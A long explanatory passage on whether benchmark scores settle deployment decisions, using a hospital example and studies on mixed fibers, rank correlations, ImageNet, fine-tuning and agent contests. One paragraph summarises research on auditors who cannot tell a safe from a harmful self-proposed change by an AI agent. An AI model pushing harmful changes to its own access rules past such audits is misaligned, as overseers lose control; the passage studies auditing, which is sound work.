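Suppose systems A and B each answer 20% of the test questions wrongly and omit the warning on 30%. The report contains only these two rates, so E(A) = E(B) = (20%, 30%). System A makes unwarned errors on 1% of questions and system B on 12%. Assume for now that these unwarned error rates are the same in use. The hospital's limit is 2%, so D(A) is "switch on" and D(B) is "leave off". No rule φ can turn the pair (20%, 30%) into both actions. A and B lie in what Mansouri and Arai call a mixed fiber.

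A benchmark fails this test exactly when it has a mixed fiber. If a rule φ is always right, two cases with the same report get the same action from φ, so both must need that action, and no fiber is mixed. Conversely, if no fiber is mixed, we can build φ by picking any case that would produce each possible report and assigning that case's right action to the report. It doesn't matter which case we pick, because all the cases with that report need the same action.

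For the same reason, computing a new score from the same report can't repair a failure. A "safety index" that averages the two rates is 25% for both A and B. Any other statistic T computed from the report alone has the form T = h(E), so T(A) = T(B) because E(A) = E(B). This includes confidence intervals and calibration summaries that use only the reported numbers. A statistic computed from the raw transcripts may separate A from B, but only because it uses evidence that the report left out.

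An incomplete report can still settle some cases. With the bounds on unwarned errors derived earlier, the two rates alone give the hospital these answers:

| Wrong answers | Warnings omitted | Possible unwarned errors | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 30% | 0% to 1% | Switch on |
| 20% | 30% | 0% to 20% | Not determined |
| 60% | 70% | 30% to 60% | Leave off |

The share of cases that lie in unmixed fibers is the certifiable fraction, and the rest are ambiguous.

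Adding the joint rate to the report distinguishes A from B. Their evidence becomes (20%, 30%, 1%) and (20%, 30%, 12%), which puts them in different fibers, and φ can now be "switch on if the last number is at most 2%". This assumes that the rates in use exactly match those in the test. If they could differ by half a percentage point, a system at 1.8% on the test could be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.3% in use, so its fiber is mixed again. Systems at 1.5% or below would still pass, and systems above 2.5% would still fail. Whether the scores determine the decision always depends on which cases S includes.

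Data from language models show how much the joint rate can add. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) recorded whether models hedged their answers, which is a rough counterpart to a warning. It found that 75.3% of wrong answers were unhedged, and that 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged ones were wrong. These figures imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong and 83% were unhedged. From those two totals alone, the rate of unhedged errors could be anywhere from 27% to 44%. The actual rate was about 33%, slightly below the 37% expected if hedging were independent of correctness. It was lower because the models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%).

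It would be risky to assume that this relation holds on another test. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on the physics and operation of MRI scanners, reports no reliable relation between hedging and error across 5,460 answers from four models. The hospital therefore needs a joint count from the system it plans to use.

### Exact scores that leave the decision open

Mansouri and Arai studied the problem in an artificial world where everything is known. Each case is a point in an eight-dimensional space, and each measurement is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates. The benchmark takes four measurements, but these cover only three independent directions. The outcome in deployment is another weighted sum, which may depend on directions the benchmark misses.

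They put 95% intervals around their predictions using conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the errors on labelled examples. The intervals were reliable only for the quantity used as the label. When the labels were benchmark responses, 94.98% of the intervals contained the benchmark response but only 10.07% contained the outcome in use. When the labels were outcomes in use, 94.42% contained that outcome.

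A two-dimensional version shows why better measurement doesn't solve this. Suppose a case has coordinates x and y, the benchmark measures x, and the outcome in use is 0.8x + 0.6y. If x is exactly 1 and y could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, the outcome lies between 0.5 and 1.1. That is enough to certify that it exceeds 0.4, but not that it exceeds 0.7, and measuring x more precisely can't change this. In general,

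|Y − ŷ| ≤ δ + R·g,

where Y is the outcome in use, ŷ the prediction from the benchmark, and δ the largest error that comes from the benchmark measurements themselves. The number g is the size of the part of the outcome that the benchmark misses (0.6 here), and R is how far cases with the same scores can differ in that direction (0.5 here).

Mansouri and Arai then set δ to zero, so that the benchmark had no error. They could certify 100% of candidates when g was 0, 69.9% when g was 0.5, and 45.4% when g was 1, the largest value they tried. Intervals that included the R·g term covered the outcome in use 94.91% of the time, without using any examples of that outcome. However, computing the term requires knowing how the outcome depends on the hidden coordinates and how far cases can differ. People who build an artificial world know this, but nobody has such a formula for patients' messages.

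The most accurate model on the benchmark can be the least useful for the decision. In one ranking of five artificial models, the model with the smallest benchmark error certified only 6% of its top 100 candidates, while a less accurate model certified all of them. This one example doesn't show how common such reversals are. In 50 control runs where all models had equal noise, the most accurate model and the best certifier differed 72% of the time, compared with the 80% expected if each were picked at random from the five models.

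A trustworthy constraint can replace a measurement. In another artificial experiment, benchmark evidence alone led to wrong decisions on 15.0% of candidates, and a cautious rule could certify only 16.1%. Adding a true constraint on the hidden coordinate raised the certified share to 97.0%, with no false certificates. The hospital could similarly have the harness attach a warning to every answer. Unwarned errors would then be impossible, whatever the two rates on the test, although patients might learn to ignore the warnings.

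### Tox21, JARVIS and Matbench

Outside artificial worlds, Mansouri and Arai mainly used data from chemistry and materials science. One source was Tox21, a public collection of laboratory tests on chemical compounds. They used the results of seven tests on nuclear receptors (proteins through which hormones act) as the evidence. The "action" was the result of an eighth test, SR-p53, which detects a cell's response to damage. Each of the seven results is active or inactive, so there are at most 2⁷ = 128 different reports.

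The reported share of mixed fibers is 97.9%, but the formula counts compounds rather than fibers. The figure therefore probably means that 97.9% of compounds have the same seven results as at least one other compound with a different eighth result.

They applied the same audit to two sets of predictions about materials. The first, from JARVIS, contained 15 public models' predictions of formation energy, which indicates how stable a material is. The action depended on whether the material's band gap, which governs how it conducts electricity, exceeded 1 electronvolt. The second, from Matbench Discovery, contained 67 files of formation-energy predictions, and the action depended on whether the material was stable. With the predictions sorted into 20 bins, the median certifiable fraction was 0% in both sets. In a smaller check on images of handwritten digits, it was unclear in a median of 22.7%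 of cases whether a classifier would still be right after the image was blurred, shifted or otherwise corrupted.

The Tox21 and JARVIS results depend partly on how the audits pair evidence with actions. A chemist would not normally expect seven tests of something else to determine the SR-p53 result, and formation energy is not a measure of band gap. Mansouri and Arai reply that they are trying to explain where wrong decisions come from, not to show that different properties differ. Matbench is closer to a substitution that people make, since researchers do use formation energy to judge stability. But they also know what each material is made of, which the audit leaves out.

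To measure wrong decisions, Mansouri and Arai replayed the choice on held-out data. For Tox21, they randomly split the compounds in half 100 times. One policy gave each held-out compound the majority action of its fiber in the other half. A more cautious policy looked up the eighth result before deciding unless the fiber had at least 50 compounds in the other half, all with the same action. For JARVIS, they used 50 splits for each of the 15 models and grouped materials with similar predictions.

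| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions from benchmark evidence alone | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Cases the cautious policy decided at once | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Cases it sent for measurement | 99.34% | 97.54% |
| Wrong decisions under the cautious policy | 0.027% | 0.128% |

The error fell from 1.19% to 0.027% because the cautious policy measured the answer for more than 99% of compounds. Measuring all of them would have brought the error to zero. All the remaining mistakes come from the few cases the policy decided without measuring, so its error rate on those cases was about 0.027 / 0.66, or 4%, in Tox21 and 5% in JARVIS. In Tox21, that is worse than the 1.19% error from following the majority for every compound. Mansouri and Arai calculate that fifty unanimous compounds rule out only disagreement rates above 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

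The paper also describes a "representative" JARVIS split in which the model with the lowest benchmark error made 613 wrong decisions and the cautious policy made none. But according to its methods section, the researchers chose the case studies that showed the largest difference between the models, so the averages in the table are a better guide.

### Choosing the next measurement

When a report leaves the decision open, the natural next step is to measure something else. A completion curve shows, for each budget b, the largest certifiable fraction achievable with extra measurements that cost at most b in total. The completion cost is the smallest budget that reaches a chosen target, such as 95% of cases.

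Suppose the hospital's two rates settle the decision for four of ten possible systems. Scoring politeness would take one day and settle no further decisions. Counting unwarned errors would take three days and settle five more, for a total of nine. A month-long pilot would settle all ten. The completion curve then stays at 40% until day three, jumps to 90%, and reaches 100% at a month. The hospital should count unwarned errors next, even if the politeness scores are quicker to get and more uncertain, because knowing them would not change any decision.

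In the artificial world, a formula predicts how much a new measurement q will help. Let r be the part of the outcome in use that the benchmark misses, and q⊥ the part of q that the benchmark doesn't already cover. Adding q reduces g² by

⟨r, q⊥⟩² / ‖q⊥‖²,

where ⟨r, q⊥⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the two point in similar directions. In the two-dimensional example, r is 0.6 in the direction of y. Measuring y removes all of it, while measuring x again removes nothing. Three measurements chosen by this formula raised the certifiable fraction from 45.8% to 70.8%. Random choices reached 59.3%, choices that resembled the benchmark 54.0%, and choices of whatever was most uncertain 47.8%.

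The real data give weaker support. In Tox21, Mansouri and Arai used half the compounds to choose which further tests to add. They could decide 5.64% of the held-out compounds with the best additional test and 6.58% with two. A classifier that also used a text description of each compound's molecular structure decided 92.0%, with 0.95% wrong decisions. Adding measurements of the same kind as the benchmark's may therefore be a poor choice when another kind of information is easy to obtain.

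In the JARVIS version, Mansouri and Arai took care to fix the choice of measurement and all the decisions in a file before scoring them against the held-out results. The chosen measurement decided 72.0% of cases with 0.54% wrong decisions, against 15.1% and 3.69% for policies that picked the most uncertain measurement or the one most like the benchmark. But there were only 187 materials and two measurements to choose from. One was formation energy with added noise, and the other was a second calculation of the band gap, which correlated 0.98 with the target. This was an easy test, because the procedure only had to select a near-copy of the target.

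*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports something loosely similar to a completion curve for language models. It tests how well a few of a new model's benchmark scores predict the rest. For GPT-4.1, the median error was 7.3 points with one known score, 3.3 with five and 2.4 with ten. An error of 2.4 points might be small enough for choosing between models that are far apart, but it is nearly five times the hospital's tolerance.

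Whether to buy a measurement also depends on its price. Mansouri and Arai express this as a fraction of the cost of one wrong decision and compute the break-even point:

break-even cost = wrong decisions avoided / cases measured.

In JARVIS, the cautious policy avoided an average of 562.2 wrong decisions per split and broke even when an extra test cost 20.7% as much as a wrong decision. In Tox21, it avoided 25.6 and broke even at 1.18%. So if a wrong decision about a Tox21 compound costs $10,000, the extra test is worth buying only if it costs less than $118.

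These figures compare the cautious policy only with trusting the benchmark, but one could also measure everything. In Tox21, the cautious policy saves 0.66% of the measurements but makes 0.027% wrong decisions, so it beats measuring everything only if a measurement costs more than about 4% of what a wrong decision costs. Trusting the benchmark already beats the cautious policy when that figure is above 1.18%, so on these averages the cautious policy is never the best of the three in Tox21. In JARVIS, it is the best when a measurement costs between about 5% and 20.7% of what a wrong decision costs.

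### Bins and tolerable errors

Tox21 results are active or inactive, so it is clear when two compounds have the same evidence. This is harder to judge with continuous scores. If the report gives predictions to ten decimal places, nearly every case has its own value and is alone in its fiber. A fiber with one member can't be mixed, so the benchmark would look complete for any decision. Somebody has to decide which scores to treat as the same, and the certifiable fraction depends on that choice.

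| Grouping of similar predictions | Certifiable, Matbench | Certifiable, JARVIS | Wrong decisions, Matbench | Wrong decisions, JARVIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 bins | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| 100 bins | 0% | 2.0% | 18.8% | 19.0% |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 25.4% | 27.1% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 5.2% | 0% | 18.8% | 19.0% |

The last two columns show the error from following the majority within each group. This error barely changes, while the certifiable fraction ranges from 0% to over a quarter. Small groups are more likely to agree by chance. In Matbench, the less common action is right for 18.8% of materials, so ten materials picked at random would all need the more common action about 12% of the time, even if the predictions carried no information. Anyone who reports a certifiable fraction for continuous scores should therefore include the grouping rule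 and the group sizes.

The same difficulty is worse for systems built on language models, because a buyer rarely has thousands of them to compare. If a dozen systems have a dozen different pairs of scores, each fiber contains only one system and so looks unmixed. The hospital can still reason about possible systems, as with A and B, or it can treat each message as a case. The evidence would then be the message's topic and whether it contains a warning, and the action would be "send" or "hold for a nurse". This would give the hospital enough cases for an audit like the one on Tox21. To rule out an error rate above 2% in a group of messages at 95% confidence, it would need to check 149 messages from that group and find no errors, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05.

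The audit software, E-zClap's *BenchCert*, could handle such data. It takes a table with columns for the evidence, the right action and any further measurements, and returns the certifiable fraction, the mixed fibers and a recommended next measurement. But someone at the hospital must first review a sample of messages to determine the right action for each case.

Exact determination is also stricter than many decisions need, since one exception in a thousand makes a fiber mixed. In Tox21, following the majority was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds, even though 97.9% were ambiguous. This error rate is low mostly because positive results are rare. Mansouri and Arai report that the best rule based on the seven tests makes 85% as many errors as giving every compound the same answer. The ratio was 89% in JARVIS and 100% in Matbench, where the predictions didn't help at all.

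The loss-aware version of the test measures expected loss instead of requiring that the decision never be wrong. The best action for each fiber is the one with the lowest expected loss, and the test averages these losses over all fibers. Suppose 100 possible systems have the same scores, 97 of them safe and three unsafe. If switching on an unsafe system is ten times as bad as leaving a safe one off, switching on gives a total loss of 3 × 10 = 30 and leaving off gives 97, so the hospital should switch the system on. If it is fifty times as bad, switching on gives 150, so the hospital should leave the system off. A further measurement is worth buying if it lowers the expected loss by more than its price.

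*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) traces this idea to David Blackwell's work in the 1950s on comparing experiments. Replacing full information with a summary is harmless for a given decision exactly when the lowest achievable expected loss doesn't rise. The loss-aware version is hard to apply because it requires knowing how common unsafe systems are among those with the same scores. Mansouri and Arai also give a worst-case version, which accepts an action if, for every case with the same scores, its loss is at most ε higher than that of the best action for that case. This version doesn't require frequencies, but it can be as strict as the exact test when the worst-case loss is very high.

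### Language models and agents

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Mansouri and Arai yet, or applied their test to language models. The underlying problem is well known in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models trained in the same way, with equal scores on held-out data, often behaved very differently in real-world settings. Neither the training nor the scores favoured one model over another, so which one a developer ended up with was arbitrary. Vishwarupe and colleagues make the same kind of argument about one model in two clinical harnesses, where the evidence is a report that describes only the model.

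*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) provides the closest counterpart for AI agents. It considers an agent that proposes a change to its own operation, such as a new rule about who may access what, and an auditor who must approve the change, hold it back or abstain before seeing it in use. If a safe change and a harmful one produce the same audit record, the auditor approves each with the same probability p, holds each back with probability q and abstains with probability r. Approving the harmful change and holding back the safe one are both errors, so the error rates are p for the harmful change and q for the safe one. Since p + q = 1 − r, at least one of these rates is (1 − r)/2 or more. An auditor who abstains 20% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time on one of the two changes.

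Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs in simulation and confirmed that nine decision rules gave the same answers for both members of every pair. Identical records guaranteed this result, so it mainly shows that the simulation didn't leak any information that distinguished the members. Their results on fresh data are more informative. After 20,000 attempted observations of harm in use, their monitor gave the right verdict by their criterion for all 272 pairs. But in a separate test of 18 combinations of rarer groups, smaller differences and missing data, it became reliable within 20,000 observations for only four combinations. The harm rates in that test were between 2.5 and 10 percentage points from the limit, so judging a rate half a point from the limit would probably take far more data. Behera and Payal don't estimate how often such pairs occur in practice.

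Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, ask the same kind of question about a company that assigns language models to different kinds of work on a fixed budget. The company has only an estimate and a range for how good each model is at each kind of work. The evidence settles the assignment if the same one is best for every combination of values within those ranges, which two calculations can check. The first finds the best assignment using the estimates. The second lowers each chosen model's quality at its assigned work to the bottom of its range, raises every alternative to the top of its range, and solves again. If the original assignment is still the best, the evidence settles it.

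For example, suppose two equally priced models score 80 and 74 on one kind of work. If each score could be wrong by 2 points, the worst case for the first model is 78 against 76, and it is still the better choice. If each could be wrong by 4, the worst case is 76 against 78, and the scores don't determine which model is better. With error ranges taken from real data, the evidence was enough to determine the choice in only one of the 210 problems that Khosravi and Huo tried. When the two calculations give different answers, the company should measure the models and kinds of work on which those answers differ, because better evidence about the others can't resolve the difference.

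They also prove that some errors can't affect the choice. The best assignment stays the same if an automatic judge overrates every model by the same amount on one kind of work, but it can change if the judge overrates one model on every kind of work, perhaps because its scores favour that model's style.

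## Testing whether rankings carry over

A company that only wants the best model for each kind of work can ignore the scores, as long as the models rank in the same order on the test as in use. The usual check is a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. It is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how much the company loses by trusting the test.

### Five systems and one swap

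Kendall's tau compares two orders pair by pair. A pair of systems is concordant if the same system is ahead in both orders, and discordant if not. With n systems and no ties, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The share of pairs in the same order is therefore (1 + τ)/2. Spearman's rho depends on how far each system moves. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks, then

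ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Because rho squares the differences, one long move lowers it more than several short ones.

Suppose a test ranks five systems A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and the hospital buys A. The table shows four ways the systems might rank in use.

| Order in use | τ | ρ | Was A the right choice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A B C D E | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.9 | No |
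| A C B D E | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| A E D C B | −0.2 | 0 | Yes |

Swapping two adjacent systems makes one of the ten pairs discordant, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 wherever the swap happens. The hospital buys the wrong system only when the swap is at the top. In the last row, the best system is still first and the other four are in reverse order, so the hospital buys the right system even though τ is negative.

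Top-choice regret measures this loss directly. It is the difference in use between the best available system and the one that came first on the test. For failure rates,

regret = (failure rate of the chosen system) − (lowest failure rate of any system).

In the second row, if A fails on 3% of messages and B on 1%, the regret is two percentage points. If A fails on 1.1%, the regret is a tenth of a point, which is too small to matter to the hospital. Tau is the same in both cases. A buyer who may have to choose the runner-up, perhaps because the winner is too expensive, also needs to know the order below first place, so it makes sense to report both tau and regret.

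### Correlations from a handful of systems

Five systems can be ranked in 120 possible orders. One matches the test's ranking exactly and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a test whose ranking is unrelated to the ranking in use would still reach a tau of 0.8 or more by chance about 4% of the time (5/120), and 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests models in long conversations in European languages, compares its ranking of five models with those of other benchmarks. Tau is 0.60 against LMArena (a ranking based on users' votes), 0.40 against GPQA Diamond, 0.20 against HLE and 0.00 against BrowseComp. The paper rightly calls these values descriptive rather than significant, since reversing the order of one pair of models changes tau by 0.2.

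A common way to approximate a 95% confidence interval for Spearman's rho is to convert the observed correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of systems, and convert both ends back. An observed correlation of 0.7 has an interval from −0.48 to 0.98 with five systems and from 0.37 to 0.87 with twenty.

This interval treats the systems as a sample from a larger population, which suits a claim about the benchmark in general. A hospital choosing among five particular systems instead needs to know whether it has tested each one on enough cases. If two systems fail on 2% and 3% of 1,000 separate cases each, the gap is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so it is too small to show which system is better. When two rankings order a pair of systems differently, one should check whether both gaps are larger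 than their margins.

*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) compares how three related measures rank 16 models that match images with text. Depending on which two measures are compared, between 20 and 39 of the 120 model pairs change order, which gives Kendall's tau values from 0.67 down to 0.35. Only one to four of those reversals exceed the margin of error on both measures, so most of the apparent disagreement could be noise.

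### Why the order survived on ImageNet

The best-known evidence that rankings can hold when scores fall comes from image recognition. Throughout the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each object. Then they ran more than 60 existing classifiers on the new test set.

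In the original paper, accuracy fell by the 11 to 14 percentage points mentioned earlier, but the order of the models was "almost exactly preserved". *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) is consistent with this, citing the study as showing that the ranks did not change significantly. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the opposite finding, that ranks fall when the data shift modestly.

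The top of the ranking did change. A classifier called PNASNet fell from first on the old test (82.9%) to third on the new one, while NASNet-A rose from fourth (82.5%) to first. But both scored 72.2% on the new test, so someone who chose PNASNet from the old ranking would have lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

Across all the classifiers, a straight line predicted new accuracy from old:

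new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Any increasing function preserves order, and since this slope is above 1, the gaps between classifiers also grew slightly. That is evidence against the explanation that scores fell because researchers had spent years tuning classifiers to the old test. Such tuning should have inflated the newest classifiers' scores most, but those classifiers lost the least. Recht and colleagues note that the result doesn't rule out tuning that inflated every score by the same amount.

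"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that its new images were slightly harder. The paper compares three test sets drawn from the same pool of photographs, which differ only in how many workers had to agree that an image showed the object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test for the first set, 3.2 points lower for the second and 2.1 points higher for the third. All the images had correct labels, and for each set a straight line fitted the relation between models' old and new accuracies well. A minor decision about data cleaning therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points but hardly affected the models' ranking.

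Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

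Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy, but the classifier with the larger s stays ahead. For example, when σ = 1 and μ = 0, two classifiers with skills s = 1.5 and s = 1 score 86% and 76%. When μ rises to 0.5, they score 76% and 64%.

Rankings carry over in the model because each classifier has only one skill and each image only one kind of difficulty. With two kinds of difficulty, the order can change. Suppose (with invented figures) that system A answers 95% of complete messages correctly but only 60% of those where the patient has left something out, while B scores 88% and 80%. If 10% of the test messages are incomplete, A scores 91.5% and B 87.2%. If half the messages in use are incomplete, A scores 77.5% and B 84%. The order reverses once more than about 26% of messages are incomplete, so the hospital could get a useful warning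 by counting the incomplete messages in its inbox.

### A dataset built to be different

Salaudeen and Hardt tested whether the ranking would hold under a much larger change. They built ImageNot, which, like ImageNet, has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, but shares no classes with it. A program chose the images from the web by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to more recent ones. They gave every design the same tuning budget and limited in advance what they could tune.

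The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but each design's improvement over earlier ones was roughly the same. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies validity theory to ImageNet, finds that rankings are also largely consistent across several ways of counting a correct answer.

Nine designs can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so the matching rankings are not luck. But the designs span about a decade of large improvements, and a ranking carries over more easily when the gaps between designs are large. Salaudeen and Hardt also acknowledge that an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues, which retrained models on smaller and older datasets, did not reproduce the rankings cleanly.

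More importantly for a buyer, ImageNot compares designs that the researchers retrained for the new task. Salaudeen and Hardt set out to test whether research on ImageNet had found designs that were better in general, and their study shows that it had. They warn against extending the result to other uses of benchmarks. The hospital buys a network that somebody else has already trained, so its situation is closer to the study by Recht and colleagues, who tested networks without retraining them.

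### Unequal preparation

Developers trained those image classifiers on the same ImageNet images, but each developer of a language model chooses its own training data, often secretly. Some language models have therefore had much more training than others for a given kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It distorts comparisons even when no developer has cheated by using the test questions themselves. Suppose training on a question format adds ten points to a model's score. If model A scores 70% without that training and model B scores 75% with it, B leads on the benchmark, but with equal training A would score 80% and lead by five points.

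Developers prepare their models for different benchmarks, so the distortion varies between benchmarks and can make their rankings disagree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove it by giving every model the same preparation before testing. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that came with training questions. For each of the 1,464 combinations of model and benchmark, they fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's training questions, kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, and scored that version on the test. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and computed Kendall's tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

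| Average agreement (Kendall's τ) | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions Open against the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks disagree about 24% of pairs of models, and 0.76 means 12%, so equal preparation halved the disagreement. A single underlying factor also accounted for more of the variation in scores, rising from 70% before fine-tuning to 86% after it.

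Zhang and colleagues have evidence that fine-tuning did not create this agreement by making the models more alike. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025 documents, which none of the models could have trained on. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78), so the later order seems to reflect something the base models already had. For models trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51, so the argument is weaker for the kind of model that most people use.

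The single factor also rises with training compute, and the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Much of the agreement may therefore come from larger models beating smaller ones on everything once preparation is equal. A buyer usually chooses among close competitors, whose order may carry over less well than the average tau across such a wide range suggests. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

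Two practical obstacles are that many newer benchmarks have no training questions and that some companies don't easily let outsiders fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the first by preparing each model with reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no training set. This made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics benchmarks, agree much more closely, and it didn't change the rankings on two benchmarks that already agreed.

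Whether a buyer needs the ranking after fine-tuning depends on what it will deploy. If the hospital plans to fine-tune a model on its own messages, it needs to know which one will be best afterwards. If it will use the system as sold, fine-tuning the models before the test would hide real differences between them. A model that already handles patients' messages well because its developer trained it on similar ones is then the better purchase. Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing is still the way to judge whether a model is ready to deploy.

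### Agents in an industrial contest

Rankings of AI agents may be less stable, though the evidence is thin. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites a 2026 study of general-purpose agents by Bandel and colleagues, who found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 across six benchmarks. The importance of that range depends on how many agents they compared. With ten agents, the confidence intervals around 0.32 and 0.85 would overlap.

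*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams built agents to diagnose faults and plan maintenance for industrial equipment. Every team had to use the same model, LLaMA-3-70B, so the contest ranked harnesses rather than models. In the planning track, teams could change only the prompt and formatting used to plan the work, and in the execution track only the code that carried out the plan. The organisers took each team's best entry on 11 public scenarios and ran it on 11 hidden ones about kinds of equipment that the teams had not seen.

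| | Planning | Execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Spearman's ρ, public against hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% interval for ρ | 0.36 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

The average score on the planning track fell by 11 points, but much of the ranking survived. The ranking seems to have been lost on the execution track, even though the average hardly changed. Someone who checked only average scores would have wrongly trusted the execution track.

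Public execution scores may still predict hidden performance, because the interval for execution includes a moderate positive correlation. The contest analysis therefore goes too far in concluding that these scores carry no signal. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which shares two authors with the contest analysis, treats the result as only suggestive. The public scores were also coarse, with only five different values among the 13 execution teams. Each team entered its best public attempt, so some high scores were probably lucky, which would weaken the correlation even if the public and hidden scenarios were equally hard. The planning interval in the table uses the approximation given earlier.

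The execution track also gives a real example of top-choice regret. The public leader solved 8 of the 11 public scenarios but only 5 of the 11 hidden ones, while two teams that solved 5 public scenarios solved 7 hidden ones. The regret from choosing the public leader is therefore at least two scenarios, or 18 percentage points. With so few scenarios, a gap of two could easily be due to chance.

Even the official winner depended on how the organisers combined the scores. They gave execution 60% of the weight and planning 40%. With equal weights, the top two teams would have changed places. Patel and colleagues tried 80 variants of the scoring formula, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

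### A proposal to rank by predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* uses this contest to argue that leaderboards should reward "predictive validity", which it defines as the correlation between ranks on a benchmark and ranks on cases outside it. It is a position paper from June 2026 that draws on earlier studies and runs no new experiment. It proposes three tests, each using a larger change than the one before:

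- Split the scenarios of one benchmark at random, rank the agents on one part and see whether the order holds on the rest.
- Rank the agents on all kinds of equipment but one, and see whether the order holds on the one left out.
- Reword the scenarios, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, and see whether the order holds when the task has not really changed.

The paper also specifies in advance the conditions under which its position would fail. For example, it expects Spearman's rho to be below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests, and at least one of the top three agents to leave the top five in 10% or more of the random splits. Setting thresholds before collecting data is good practice, but the first one is too easy to meet. Measurement error alone lowers an observed correlation, so a benchmark with few scenarios could give a rho below 0.85 even if the agents'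 true order never changed. Interpreting the result would require knowing how far rho falls when the same agents repeat the same kind of test.

The second condition is closer to what a buyer cares about, because it concerns the agents that somebody might choose.

A correlation describes a benchmark, not an agent, so it can't rank agents by itself. The paper therefore suggests scoring each agent by its average result, minus one penalty for how much its rank varies across the three tests and another for how much its results vary between scenarios. Nobody has yet set the weights. As written, the first penalty treats an agent that rises from fifth place to first on unfamiliar equipment the same as one that falls from first to fifth, though a buyer would want to tell them apart.

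### Finding test items that resemble a use

A buyer might hope to avoid these problems by testing only on questions that resemble its own use. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for finding such questions. The user describes a use in plain words, such as "using meal descriptions to measure calorie intake", and a language model writes three sample test questions for it in different formats. The tool then finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark collections, and the same language model removes any that are obviously off topic.

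Ten language-technology practitioners judged whether the results were relevant. On a scale from 0 to 1, average relevance was 0.96 for broad topics and 0.74 for specific applications. The practitioners checked only the topics and applications with the best automatic scores, so typical results are probably less relevant.

The tool quickly shows what benchmarks leave out. When Diddee and colleagues searched for items about writing functions in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 10% for the programming language Go. A firm that works in Go would learn little from a high "coding" score on those benchmarks.

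To see whether rankings held, they took uses for which a dedicated benchmark already exists. They ranked eight models on that benchmark and again on the items the tool had found elsewhere. Small sets of items give unstable rankings anyway, so they corrected for this with

Δ = τ(small sample of the benchmark, whole benchmark) − τ(found items, small sample of the benchmark).

Each sample is the same size as the set of found items, and each tau is an average over 50 random draws. If tau is 0.8 between a small sample and the whole benchmark but only 0.3 between the found items and such samples, then Δ is 0.5, and small sample size alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

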